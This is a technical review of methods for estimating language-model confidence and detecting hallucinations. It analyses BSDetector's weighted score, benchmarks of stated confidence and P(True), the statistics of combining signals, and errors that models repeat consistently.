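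Li and colleagues' benchmark shows that how the model is asked makes a large difference. The table gives average AUROCs over the benchmark's 17 datasets. The Llama models date from 2024 and the Qwen models from 2025. The last column is an agreement measure based on NLI.

| Model | Stated confidence | P(True) | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.580 | 0.672 | 0.679 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.638 | 0.697 | 0.696 |
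| Qwen3 8B | 0.595 | 0.718 | 0.625 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.618 | 0.706 | 0.622 |

P(True) beat stated confidence on every model, and on the Qwen models it also beat agreement by a wide margin. Li and colleagues conclude that self-reported confidence is "poorly aligned with factual truthfulness". That conclusion is fair for stated confidence but too harsh for self-assessment in general, because P(True) is also a form of self-assessment.

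P(True) and stated confidence also differ in how much the model writes before judging its answer. The P(True) prompt asks for a grade at the end of the reply, so the model can discuss the answer first. In measurements on Llama 3.2 3B, P(True) replies averaged 68 tokens and stated-confidence replies averaged 3. Part of P(True)'s lead may therefore come from this discussion, as with BSDetector's lead over the one-word judges.

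Li and colleagues also ran seven of the datasets on a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. There, stated confidence beat NLI agreement on all seven. This looks like evidence that larger models assess themselves better, but the averages over those seven datasets suggest a different reason:

| Signal | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.685 | 0.707 |
| P(True) | 0.722 | 0.740 |
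| Agreement | 0.702 | 0.645 |

Both forms of self-assessment improved by only about 0.02, while agreement fell by almost 0.06. Stated confidence scored higher than agreement mainly because the larger model's samples were less informative.

### Reasoning models

Del and colleagues provide the best evidence that self-assessment has improved. They had three open-weight reasoning models give a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer. The confidence from a single run had an average AUROC of 0.713 on mathematics, 0.738 on other science and technical subjects and 0.685 on the humanities, compared with 0.761, 0.732 and 0.693 for agreement among five samples. Outside mathematics, the stated confidence from one run was about as informative as agreement among five complete runs.

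The likely reason is that these models state the number after a long chain of thought, in which they may have noticed a contradiction or failed to find a proof. In the study of small models, longer reasoning correlated with lower stated confidence in one model (−0.41), and most of the effect remained after adjusting for question difficulty.

If the reasoning matters most, the wording of the request should matter less. Del and colleagues found roughly that when they compared six methods on a selection of their tasks. Three methods asked for a confidence score together with the answer, and three used a second pass in which the model read the whole chain of thought and scored it.

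| Method | Mathematics | Other science | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a number | 0.732 | 0.772 | 0.700 |
| Ask it to check its reasoning first | 0.708 | 0.770 | 0.706 |
| Ask it to reflect on its certainty | 0.694 | 0.761 | 0.714 |
| Second pass: score the answer | 0.704 | 0.762 | 0.718 |
| Second pass: verify the steps | 0.738 | 0.764 | 0.715 |
| Second pass: look for hedging | 0.676 | 0.720 | 0.680 |

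Simply asking the model for a number was best or nearly best on mathematics and science. The second passes gained at most 0.018 over it and required another run of the model. Looking for expressions of doubt in the chain of thought was the worst method in every subject, so a reasoning model's hedging is a poorer guide than the number it gives.

Stated confidence also improves when averaged over several samples. Del and colleagues averaged it over the samples that gave the most common answer. With eight samples, AUROC rose to 0.814 on mathematics, 0.783 on other science and 0.726 on the humanities, each slightly higher than the AUROC for agreement among the same number of samples.

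These averages combine subjects with very different scores. A single stated confidence scored 0.792 on business and engineering questions but only 0.574 on law, where even agreement between two samples did better, at 0.614. A model that misunderstands a legal rule may well apply its mistaken version without difficulty and so remain confident.

### The largest models of 2026

Chen and Mueller avoided numerical scales in 2023 because models' scores clustered, and this still happens. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question answering by AI agents, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers a confidence score between 90 and 100. In one of the audit's two conditions, its 123 answers in that range had an average confidence of 98.5, and 83% of them were right. In the other condition, 118 of 123 answers were in the range. Only one of the remaining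 five was right, so lower scores were a useful warning, but the model rarely gave them.

Grouping those 123 answers by range (60–79, 80–89 and 90–100) and treating answers in the same range as ties gives an AUROC of about 0.57. Accounting for differences within the top range, such as between 95 and 99, could change that figure. In the same audit, ratings from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 were more widely spread, and in the first condition its confidence was close to its accuracy.

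Calibration also depends on the task. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) tested models on telling generated faces from real ones. Most models in the June 2026 group were overconfident, one by 29 percentage points. In the July group, GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy, but it was about 16 points overconfident in the question-answering audit. Confidence also distinguished right from wrong judgements better in the leading July models than in any June model.

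*ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports more mixed results on a private set of multiple-choice questions. Calibration generally improved with model size and reasoning effort, but newer models were not always better. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best result, though it was consistently underconfident, a rare fault in these studies. Two models did better than the human tester.

There is less evidence on how well these models' confidence ranks their answers. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared successive GPT, Claude and Gemini models as judges of whether a text is faithful to its source. Newer models, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave verdicts that were more consistent with their stated confidence. Their confidence is therefore a better indication of what they decided, but the decision can still be wrong.

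Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* They had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50% likely to prove or disprove, and give a probability of success for each. After removing 13 in an audit, they had it attempt the other 87. Its probabilities ranked successes above failures with an AUROC of 0.714. The model gave these probabilities before attempting the problems, so they are forecasts rather than assessments of a finished answer. The selection also excluded conjectures that the model rated itself unlikely to resolve, which would probably have been the easiest to rank.

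## The BSDetector score: a fixed weighted sum of the two

BSDetector's confidence score, C, is a weighted average of observed consistency, O, and self-reflection certainty, S:

$$C = \beta O + (1-\beta)S$$

Chen and Mueller (2023), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Answers from Any Language Model*, set β to 0.7 for every model and dataset, so agreement among the samples makes up 70% of the score and the model's assessment of its own answer makes up 30%. They combined the two because they expected such different signals to complement each other. They do not explain why they chose 0.7, but a fixed weight lets people use the score on a new model without first collecting graded answers.

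In the Canberra example, O is 0.563 and S is 0.75, so

$$C = 0.7 \times 0.563 + 0.3 \times 0.75 = 0.394 + 0.225 = 0.619$$

If the model had called Canberra correct both times, S would be 1 and C would be 0.694. If the reference answer had been Sydney, O would be 0.08. C would then be 0.056 if the model called Sydney wrong both times and 0.356 if it called Sydney correct both times. Canberra, the right answer, scores higher in either case because the samples favour it so strongly.

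The conference version of the paper gives backwards advice for setting β. Chen and Mueller write that β should be larger the more one trusts the model to assess itself, but β multiplies O, so raising it gives self-assessment less influence. In the 2023 version, the same sentence refers to a different weight, set to 0.3, which multiplies S, so the advice is correct. They seem to have changed the notation without updating the sentence. The conference version also omits the values of both weights, so the 0.7 here and the 0.8 inside observed consistency come from the 2023 version.

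### What the weights imply

Since O is itself a weighted sum, the full score has three parts:

$$C = 0.56\,\bar{s} + 0.14\,\bar{r} + 0.30\,S$$

Here $\bar{s}$ is the average non-contradiction score from the NLI model and $\bar{r}$ is the share of samples that match the reference answer exactly. For Canberra, these are 0.604 and 0.4. The three parts of the score are 0.338, 0.056 and 0.225, which again add up to 0.619.

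With five samples, replacing one exact match with a flat contradiction lowers C by 0.14. Changing one of the two self-assessment verdicts from "correct" to "incorrect" lowers it by 0.15, and changing it to "not sure" lowers it by 0.075. One "incorrect" verdict therefore counts about as much as one contradictory sample. Agreement has more influence overall because there are five samples and only two verdicts.

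Some combinations of the two signals give these scores:

| | S = 0 (called wrong twice) | S = 0.5 | S = 1 (called correct twice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| O = 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| O = 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| O = 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| O = 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.44 |

Chen and Mueller added self-assessment for the case in the top left cell, where the model repeats an error but labels it incorrect when asked to check. BSDetector lowers the score of that answer from 1.00 to 0.70. But a correct answer with middling agreement (O = 0.5) scores only 0.65, even if the model labels it correct both times it is asked. Any threshold that accepts the correct answer therefore also accepts the wrong one.

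This ordering holds only if β is above 2/3, because the unanimous answer that the model rejects scores β and the endorsed answer with O = 0.5 scores 1 − 0.5β. At β = 0.65, the endorsed answer would rank higher. Neither order is right for every model. A low weight on S helps if a model often rejects its own correct answers, but 0.30 is too low if its rejections are nearly always justified. More generally, raising S from 0 to 1 adds as much to the score as raising O by 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. When two answers differ in O by more than that, self-assessment can't change which one ranks higher.

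Long answers can't normally score above 0.86, even when the model gives its own answer the highest rating, because their O rarely exceeds 0.8. Yet Chen and Mueller show a drafted legal clause with a confidence of 0.940 and a chatbot's paragraph about survivors of the *Titanic* with 0.934. With the 2023 weights, either score would require at least three of the five samples to reproduce the whole text exactly. These demonstrations probably used different weights or a modified method, so they are a poor guide for setting a threshold.

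### The main experiment

Chen and Mueller tested BSDetector on Text-Davinci-003 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, OpenAI models that were current in 2023 and are now obsolete. The questions came from the GSM8K, SVAMP, CSQA and TriviaQA datasets. Each dataset supplies correct answers, but TriviaQA's lists of correct answers are incomplete, so they also checked the models' TriviaQA answers by hand.

They compared BSDetector with three simpler scores:

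- Likelihood is the log-probability of the answer divided by its length. OpenAI did not supply token probabilities for GPT-3.5 Turbo, so this score covers only the older model.
- Temperature sampling is the NLI baseline that appeared earlier as "simple agreement".
- Self-reflection is S used alone.

These are all the AUROCs:

| Model and dataset | Likelihood | Temperature sampling | Self-reflection | BSDetector |
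|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-Davinci-003, GSM8K | 0.647 | 0.614 | 0.521 | 0.867 |
| Text-Davinci-003, CSQA | 0.490 | 0.540 | 0.539 | 0.743 |
| Text-Davinci-003, SVAMP | 0.668 | 0.653 | 0.619 | 0.936 |
| Text-Davinci-003, TriviaQA | 0.708 | 0.769 | 0.653 | 0.828 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, GSM8K | n/a | 0.660 | 0.831 | 0.951 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, CSQA | n/a | 0.583 | 0.506 | 0.769 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, SVAMP | n/a | 0.671 | 0.839 | 0.927 |
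| GPT-3.5 Turbo, TriviaQA | n/a | 0.689 | 0.655 | 0.817 |

BSDetector ranks first in every row. Its lead over the best of the other scores ranges from 0.059 (Text-Davinci-003 on TriviaQA) to 0.268 (the same model on SVAMP) and averages 0.159. The paper gives no margins of error, but most of these leads are too large and too consistent to be chance.

BSDetector also kept its advantage when one of its components was weak. Self-reflection was nearly useless for Text-Davinci-003 on GSM8K but strong for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and BSDetector came first both times with the same weights. This is the strongest evidence in the table for a combined score, because a single signal chosen on one model might be the wrong choice for the next.

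Chen and Mueller report only AUROC and no calibration measure such as ECE, although they say, under a heading about calibration, that these results show BSDetector's confidence "well aligns with accuracy". The experiment doesn't show that answers scoring about 0.62 are right about 62% of the time, and there is no reason to expect this, because nobody fitted the average's weights to accuracy. Their examples also show that the score is hard to interpret. GPT-3.5's answer that the pancreas produces insulin got 0.839, a modest score for a correct answer to an easy question. If the model endorsed that answer twice, its observed consistency was only 0.77.

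### How much of the lead comes from combining?

Temperature sampling lacks BSDetector's chain of thought, exact-match term and self-assessment, so any of the three could be the cause when BSDetector beats it. The table therefore doesn't show that two signals together beat either one alone.

Self-reflection is a fairer baseline because its prompts ask the model to write an analysis before giving a verdict. But GPT-3.5 Turbo's self-reflection was close to guessing on CSQA, so beating it there means little.

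The GPT-3.5 Turbo ablation without chain of thought helps to separate the causes, because it puts BSDetector's agreement signal on nearly the same footing as temperature sampling:

| Dataset | Best single score | BSDetector without chain of thought | Full BSDetector |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.831 (self-reflection) | 0.837 | 0.951 |
| CSQA | 0.583 (sampling) | 0.665 | 0.769 |
| SVAMP | 0.839 (self-reflection) | 0.882 | 0.927 |
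| TriviaQA | 0.689 (sampling) | 0.792 | 0.817 |

Without chain of thought, BSDetector's lead over the best single score on GSM8K shrinks from 0.120 to 0.006, so nearly all of its best-known result depends on chain of thought. Averaged over the four datasets, the lead falls from 0.131 to 0.059, a little under half of its original size. Some of the remaining lead must come from the exact-match term, at least on CSQA and TriviaQA, where the best single score was temperature sampling, which doesn't include that term.

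On TriviaQA, by contrast, BSDetector keeps 0.103 of its 0.128 lead without chain of thought. Removing the exact-match term from the full method lowered performance there by only 0.023, so self-assessment probably accounts for much of the rest of the lead.

Chen and Mueller did not publish this ablation for Text-Davinci-003, but a rough calculation can stand in for it. Suppose that two signals are independent, and that each has a bell-shaped distribution with the same spread for right and wrong answers. Convert each AUROC to a z-value, the point on the standard bell curve with that share of the area below it. The best weighted sum then has a z-value of

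$$z = \sqrt{z_1^2 + z_2^2}$$

and converting back gives its AUROC. For the published temperature sampling and self-reflection scores, the results are:

| Text-Davinci-003 | Sampling | Self-reflection | Predicted for the two combined | BSDetector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.614 | 0.521 | 0.616 | 0.867 |
| CSQA | 0.540 | 0.539 | 0.556 | 0.743 |
| SVAMP | 0.653 | 0.619 | 0.690 | 0.936 |
| TriviaQA | 0.769 | 0.653 | 0.798 | 0.828 |

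These assumptions are crude, because S has only five possible values and two signals can do better than predicted if they tend to err in opposite directions. Still, combining two signals that are barely better than guessing on CSQA would not normally give 0.743. On the first three datasets, most of BSDetector's lead must come from better samples and a better comparison between them. TriviaQA is again the exception, because the prediction there is close to the real result.

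The better samples probably mattered even more for this model, because its reference answers, written without chain of thought, were right on only 12.5% of the GSM8K questions. If its samples were more accurate, as GPT-3.5 Turbo's were, comparing the two meant checking a weak answer against a stronger one, which is a good way to find errors. But a user whose model already reasons before it answers has no stronger version to compare with, and can't expect the same AUROC.

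The paper doesn't report the AUROC for observed consistency (O) alone, which would show whether the combined score improves on it. Neither version of the paper tries other values of β. Both tests would have taken little extra work, since setting β to 1 in the existing data gives observed consistency alone. O by itself could match the combined score on some of these datasets, especially CSQA, where S had almost nothing to contribute.

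The comparison of compute also has a gap. BSDetector makes eight calls to the model per question: one for the reference answer, five for the samples and two for self-assessment. Temperature sampling makes six. Chen and Mueller state that temperature sampling still did worse with twice as many samples, but the table they cite for this contains only BSDetector results, with five and ten samples.

They do say that fair baselines are hard to build, because performance depends so much on how carefully someone writes the prompts, and that beating them was not necessarily the goal. They also cite surveys in which users of their chat application found the scores helpful for spotting hallucinations, but give no figures.

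### Tests on later models

Outside researchers have mostly tested BSDetector's components or close variants of them. The nearest thing to a test of the whole idea on later models comes from Cleanlab, where both Chen and Mueller worked. *Automatically detecting LLM hallucinations with models like GPT-4o and Claude* (Goh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) evaluates the Trustworthy Language Model (TLM), Cleanlab's later scoring system. Mueller is one of the article's four authors, so the test is not independent. The article also does not give TLM's formula, and TLM's results may be due in large part to changes made since BSDetector.

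They compared TLM with a self-rating from 1 to 5, which the model gave after explaining its reasoning, and with perplexity, which they could not compute through Anthropic's interface. ARC contains school science questions, and Diagnosis asks the model to match a patient's symptoms to a condition. In this table of AUROCs, "best single" is the better of the two signals.

| Dataset | GPT-4o, best single | GPT-4o, TLM | GPT-4o mini, best single | GPT-4o mini, TLM | Claude 3 Haiku, self-rating | Claude 3 Haiku, TLM |
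|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.640 | 0.817 | 0.715 | 0.809 | 0.551 | 0.775 |
| ARC | 0.815 | 0.850 | 0.754 | 0.867 | 0.518 | 0.619 |
| SVAMP | 0.612 | 0.788 | 0.863 | 0.933 | 0.512 | 0.855 |
| GSM8K | 0.504 | 0.659 | 0.886 | 0.913 | 0.479 | 0.745 |
| Diagnosis | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.668 | 0.697 | 0.538 | 0.679 |

TLM had the highest AUROC in 14 of the 15 comparisons. The exception was Diagnosis with GPT-4o, where perplexity was slightly higher. Goh and colleagues also measured accuracy after dropping the lowest-scoring fifth of answers. On TriviaQA with GPT-4o, the remaining answers were 94.8% correct with TLM and 89.8% with perplexity. On GSM8K with GPT-4o mini, they were 82.1% correct with TLM and 84.2% with the self-rating, even though TLM had the higher AUROC.

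These results show that a more elaborate score could still beat a single self-rating on 2024 models. Like the BSDetector paper, though, they omit the most important comparison, which is with agreement among samples on its own. The very large leads on Claude 3 Haiku are over a self-rating that was close to guessing on every dataset.

The self-ratings are also evidence against using one weight for every model. On GSM8K, the same prompt gave an AUROC of 0.886 with GPT-4o mini and 0.504 with GPT-4o. If BSDetector's own questions varied as much, a weight of 0.30 on S would be too high for one model and too low for the other, and a user would need graded answers to tell which.

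BSDetector's formula is still in use in uqlm, a free software toolkit from the healthcare company CVS Health, which applies it whenever a user asks for an ensemble without choosing the signals. The toolkit's documentation page, *BS Detector*, gives the weights as 0.56, 0.14 and 0.30. The page describes samples drawn from the same prompt as the reference answer, with no added chain of thought, so the default is closer to the version of BSDetector that scored 0.837 on GSM8K than to the one that scored 0.951.

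Its self-assessment may also be weaker. Bouchard and Chauhan, who wrote the toolkit, used a self-judge that gave no analysis and performed close to chance on SVAMP. At a weight of 0.30, the harm from such a signal depends on how it fails. If the judge labels almost every answer correct, it adds the same 0.30 to nearly every score and the ranking barely changes. If it labels answers at random, with correct and incorrect equally likely, then in a quarter of all right-wrong pairs it labels the wrong answer correct and the right one incorrect. In those pairs, the wrong answer scores higher unless the right one leads by more than 0.43 in agreement.

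In the conference version of their paper, Bouchard and Chauhan tested weighted sums on four models and six datasets. Their ensemble had a higher AUROC than the best single signal in 18 of 24 cases. But they fitted its weights to graded answers, so the result supports weighted sums in general more than BSDetector's particular weights.

Some evidence also suggests that BSDetector's two component signals are weaker on some newer models. Li and colleagues tested Qwen3 8B, a 2025 model, on all four of BSDetector's datasets. The model's stated confidence had AUROCs from 0.500 on GSM8K to 0.602 on CSQA. A measure that compares samples by their word embeddings ranged from 0.555 on SVAMP to 0.642 on TriviaQA. By the same rough calculation as before, the best sum of these two signals would reach only about 0.66 on TriviaQA, and less on the other datasets. BSDetector uses different signals, so the full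 method could do better, but its signals would have to be much stronger than these to come near its 2023 results.

The largest of the three weights, 0.56 on the NLI comparison, has had a more direct check. In 2023 this choice looked well founded on TriviaQA, where BSDetector's comparison clearly beat plain word overlap. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) compared single signals on the same dataset with two small models, using 200 questions for each:

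| Signal | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap with the samples | 0.836 | 0.873 |
| NLI comparison with the samples | 0.723 | 0.856 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.691 | 0.892 |
| Token margin (from token probabilities) | 0.718 | 0.887 |

Word overlap was the best of the four on Llama and ahead of the NLI comparison on both models, though with so few questions none of these differences is statistically reliable. Before the run, word overlap was predicted to keep up with the agreement measures on at least half of the models, and it did so on both. TriviaQA answers are usually a few words long, so two answers with the same meaning often share most of their words, and an NLI model adds little. For such short answers, the four-to-one weighting of NLI over exact match has little support outside the original experiment.

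## Why two signals can beat one, and which errors both miss

Two signals can make different mistakes. A right answer may get low agreement because the model phrases it in several ways, but still get a high self-assessment. Adding the two signals cancels some of these errors, so the combined score can rank answers better than either signal alone. The gain depends on how strong each signal is and how often both are wrong on the same answers.

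### The arithmetic of the gain

Suppose a signal follows one bell curve among right answers and another among wrong answers, with the same spread. Rescale the signal so that each curve has a standard deviation of 1. The distance between the two averages is then the signal's separation, d. For a random right answer and a random wrong one, the difference in score averages d and has a standard deviation of √2, because both scores vary. AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive:

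$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Here Φ(x) is the share of the standard bell curve that lies below x. An AUROC of 0.75 corresponds to a separation of 0.954.

Now add two signals with separations $d_1$ and $d_2$ and weights $w_1$ and $w_2$. The separation of the sum is the distance between its averages divided by its standard deviation:

$$d = \frac{w_1 d_1 + w_2 d_2}{\sqrt{w_1^2 + w_2^2 + 2\rho w_1 w_2}}$$

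The correlation ρ describes how far the two signals rise and fall together among answers of the same kind, right or wrong. The best weights are proportional to $d_1 - \rho d_2$ and $d_2 - \rho d_1$. Substituting them gives

$$d^2 = \frac{d_1^2 + d_2^2 - 2\rho d_1 d_2}{1-\rho^2}$$

The rough calculation used earlier for Text-Davinci-003 is the special case ρ = 0. *Combining Biomarkers to Improve Diagnostic Accuracy in Detecting Diseases With Group‐Tested Data* gives a more general formula, which it credits to Su and Liu, that allows the spreads and correlations to differ between the two groups.

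If two signals each have an AUROC of 0.75 and are independent, combining them gives d² = 2 × 0.954² = 1.82 and an AUROC of 0.83. If their correlation is 0.8, d² is only 1.01 and the combined AUROC is 0.76.

| Correlation between the signals | AUROC of the best sum |
|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.87 |
| 0 | 0.83 |
| 0.3 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 |
| 0.8 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.75 |

Medical researchers combine test results in the same way. *Optimizing the diagnostic power with gastric emptying scintigraphy at multiple time points* reports a simulation in which the gain from combining results faded once the correlation between them reached about 0.7.

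Correlation also limits the value of adding more signals. *A tutorial on cue combination and Signal Detection Theory* (Jones, 2016) explains, for human perception, that combining N independent signals of equal strength increases separation by a factor of up to √N. Four independent signals that each score 0.75 would together reach 0.91. But if every pair has a correlation of 0.5, no number of these signals can exceed 0.83, the score that two independent ones reach.

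The correlation between the two signals must be computed separately for right and wrong answers. It will usually look higher over all answers together, because two useful signals both tend to be higher for right answers. If half the answers are wrong, two signals that each have an AUROC of 0.75 and are independent within each group still have an overall correlation of about 0.19.

A weaker signal can be informative alone and still add nothing to a stronger one. This happens when their correlation ρ equals the ratio of their separations, $d_2/d_1$. For example, with separations of 1 and 0.5 (AUROCs of 0.76 and 0.64), the best weight on the weaker signal is zero at a correlation of 0.5 and negative at higher correlations.

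### When a fixed sum does harm

The formula assumes the best weights, and finding them takes graded answers. A fixed sum can do worse than its stronger signal. Take two independent signals with separations of 1.5 and 0.2:

| Score | Separation | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger signal alone | 1.50 | 0.86 |
| Weaker signal alone | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Equal-weight sum | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| Best weighted sum | 1.51 | 0.86 |

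The equal-weight sum gives the weak signal's noise as much influence as the strong signal's information. Adding the weak signal gains only 0.002 here even with the best weights, and loses 0.05 with equal weights. A 70:30 split like BSDetector's would give 0.85 if the stronger signal had the larger weight, but 0.71 if it had the smaller one.

An equal-weight sum of two independent signals outperforms the stronger one alone only if the weaker signal has at least 41% of the stronger signal's separation, which in this example means an AUROC of about 0.67. If the two signals have a correlation of 0.5, the minimum rises to 73%.

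This model is idealised. BSDetector's self-assessment has only five possible values, and agreement scores cluster at the maximum when a language model answers easy questions the same way every time. A single bell curve also does not describe all wrong answers well, because some get low confidence scores on every signal and others get high scores on every signal.

Suppose 40% of a model's errors have the same scores as right answers on every available signal. Arana and colleagues found unanimous samples for roughly this share of errors. A combined score can do no better than chance on these errors, so even if it ranks every other error correctly, its AUROC is at most 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80, however the signals are weighted.

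### Errors that the model repeats

TruthfulQA includes a question about who first refused to give up her bus seat to a white passenger during the US civil rights movement. Llama 3 8B Instruct consistently chose Rosa Parks. The dataset's answer is the much less famous Claudette Colvin, who refused nine months earlier. A model that has learned the popular version of this story will probably repeat it in every sample and then endorse it when asked to check. The agreement and self-assessment scores would both be high, and so would any weighted sum of them.

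Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how well detectors find such errors. They generated one answer at temperature 0 and 15 more at temperature 0.5. They called a wrong answer a self-consistent error if an NLI model judged all 16 answers to have the same meaning. They then built two test sets with equal numbers of errors, one with only self-consistent errors and the other with only inconsistent ones. They added correct answers to both sets.

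The tests used four models from 2024, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on trivia and science questions. These are average AUROCs over the eight combinations of model and dataset:

| Signal | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Token probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Probe of internal activations | 0.91 | 0.81 |

Semantic entropy's score drops sharply because the errors were selected for agreement between samples. It falls below 0.5 because some right answers vary between samples, which makes them look less reliable than the errors. The drops in the other rows, for P(True) and token probability, are more informative because neither signal was used to select the errors.

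P(True) still did better than chance on these errors, so adding self-assessment to agreement can detect some of them. But its AUROC varied from 0.53 to 0.75, so giving it a fixed weight is risky. The probe, a small classifier trained on graded answers, did much better, but it needs access to the model's internal activations. Its average AUROC on self-consistent errors also fell to 0.75 when Tan and colleagues trained it on one dataset and tested it on the other.

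Tan and colleagues counted errors on the science questions for nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. As model size increased, inconsistent errors became much rarer, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Checking whether a model's answers agree therefore misses a larger share of the errors in larger models.

### Do detectors measure correctness or consistency?

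The Rosa Parks example comes from *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026), which tests consistency in another way. It varies the prompt without changing the question, for instance by shuffling the answer options or the worked examples. For each question, it calculates the chance that two randomly chosen versions of the prompt lead to the same answer, and it calls the answer consistent if that chance is at least 0.8.

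A model's overall accuracy can stay steady while many of its answers change. Llama 2 13B Chat's accuracy on Med-HALT's medical questions was about 35% under every ordering of the options, but its answers to 61% of the questions changed at least once. On TruthfulQA, by contrast, most errors persisted across prompts.

Ganesh and colleagues then asked whether four detection scores differed more between right and wrong answers or between consistent and inconsistent ones. They tested 16 models released between 2021 and 2024. For each model, they averaged each score separately over right and wrong answers, then used a Wilcoxon test to check whether the difference was reliable across models. They did the same for consistent and inconsistent answers.

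The table gives the p-values, with correctness first and consistency second. A low p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce a difference this regular. In Wiki-FACTOR, models pick the true continuation of a Wikipedia passage.

| Detection score | TruthfulQA | Wiki-FACTOR | Med-HALT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.899 / <0.001 | 0.039 / <0.001 | <0.001 / <0.001 |
| Entropy over the options | 0.063 / <0.001 | <0.001 / <0.001 | 0.404 / <0.001 |
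| Similarity of internal states | 0.782 / 0.025 | 0.231 / 0.003 | 0.003 / 0.008 |
| Self-assessment | 0.065 / <0.001 | 0.001 / 0.058 | 0.003 / <0.001 |

At the 0.05 significance level, the scores differed with answer consistency in 11 of 12 cases but with correctness in only 6. None of those 6 cases was on TruthfulQA, where persistent errors are most common.

None of the four detectors compares several answers, yet even the self-assessment score, a version of P(True), tended to follow consistency. If self-assessment partly measures the same thing as agreement between answers, the two are positively correlated, and combining them helps less than it would if they were independent.

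Ganesh and colleagues overstate their case when they conclude that detectors find "consistency, not correctness". Half of the correctness tests were significant, and on Wiki-FACTOR, self-assessment followed correctness more reliably than consistency. A p-value also doesn't measure how well a score ranks individual answers, and averaging over each model's answers discards most of the information that AUROC would use. The study covers only multiple-choice questions, basic detectors and models that are now old.

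### Testing how fragile an answer is

A model's internal workings might reveal an error that its answers and its opinions of them don't. In *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026) propose a test for what they call stubborn hallucinations. They argue that a model learns a well-supported fact from many contexts, so its answer should survive small disturbances, whereas a memorised error has less support and should be more fragile.

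Their method takes the model's answer and picks out the main name or entity in it. It then calculates the gradient, which shows how the weights in the model's last block would have to change to make that entity more probable. Next, it adds random noise to the numerical representation of the question and calculates the gradient again. The score is

$$G = \lVert g \rVert \,\bigl(1 - \cos(g, g')\bigr)$$

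where $g$ is the original gradient and $g'$ the one after the noise. A large score means that the original gradient was large and that the noise changed its direction, which suggests an error.

Liew and colleagues isolated errors that a model repeats across samples by drawing five samples per question at temperature 1 and keeping only questions on which the samples largely agreed. P(False) in this table is P(True) in reverse. All figures are AUROCs.

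| Model and dataset | Semantic entropy | P(False) | Gradient sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, TriviaQA | 0.687 | 0.537 | 0.698 |
| Llama 2 7B, SQuAD | 0.584 | 0.580 | 0.737 |
| Llama 2 7B, Google queries | 0.612 | 0.675 | 0.702 |
| Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | 0.663 | 0.626 | 0.719 |
| Llama 3 8B, SQuAD | 0.592 | 0.498 | 0.782 |
| Llama 3 8B, Google queries | 0.715 | 0.655 | 0.766 |

Gradient sensitivity was best in every row, by a wide margin on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. The filter can't have removed all disagreement, because discrete semantic entropy, which only counts meanings, reached 0.761 on the last dataset. It would have been close to 0.5 if all the samples it used had agreed. This makes the test milder than Tan and colleagues' set of errors with 16 matching answers.

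The advantage also depends on how answers are graded. On the full datasets, gradient sensitivity ranked first in all 12 comparisons when Liew and colleagues graded answers with BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning, but in only 6 when they used a measure of word overlap. On TruthfulQA, gradient sensitivity scored between 0.658 and 0.699 on three models. P(False), which uses no gradients, came within about 0.01 of it on two of them.

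Some direct evidence supports the proposed explanation. In a sample of 50 facts and 50 stubborn errors, the curvature of the model's loss, a standard measure of fragility, was 2.5 times as high for the errors as for the facts. But the mathematical argument assumes a small disturbance, and for Llama 3 8B the default noise was 14 times as large as the representation it disturbed, so the method may work for a different reason.

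The score also requires the model's weights to calculate gradients, and it suits short factual answers better than long arguments or code. Liew and colleagues warn that it may flag true but rare facts, because a model may have memorised them in the same fragile way.

### Comparing different models

Asking other models the same question can also reveal errors that one model repeats. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error, so most of these errors depended on the model.

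Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, turn this idea into a score called total uncertainty. The team, led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), starts with disagreement among a model's own samples:

$$\text{AU} = 1 - \text{average similarity within the model}$$

AU stands for aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty, EU, measures how much less the model agrees with other models than with itself:

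$$\text{EU} = \text{average similarity within the model} - \text{average similarity to other models}$$

Total uncertainty is their sum:

$$\text{TU} = \text{AU} + \text{EU} = 1 - \text{average similarity to other models}$$

The model's similarity to itself cancels out when the two signals are added, so the sum measures only how much the model's answers differ from those of other models.

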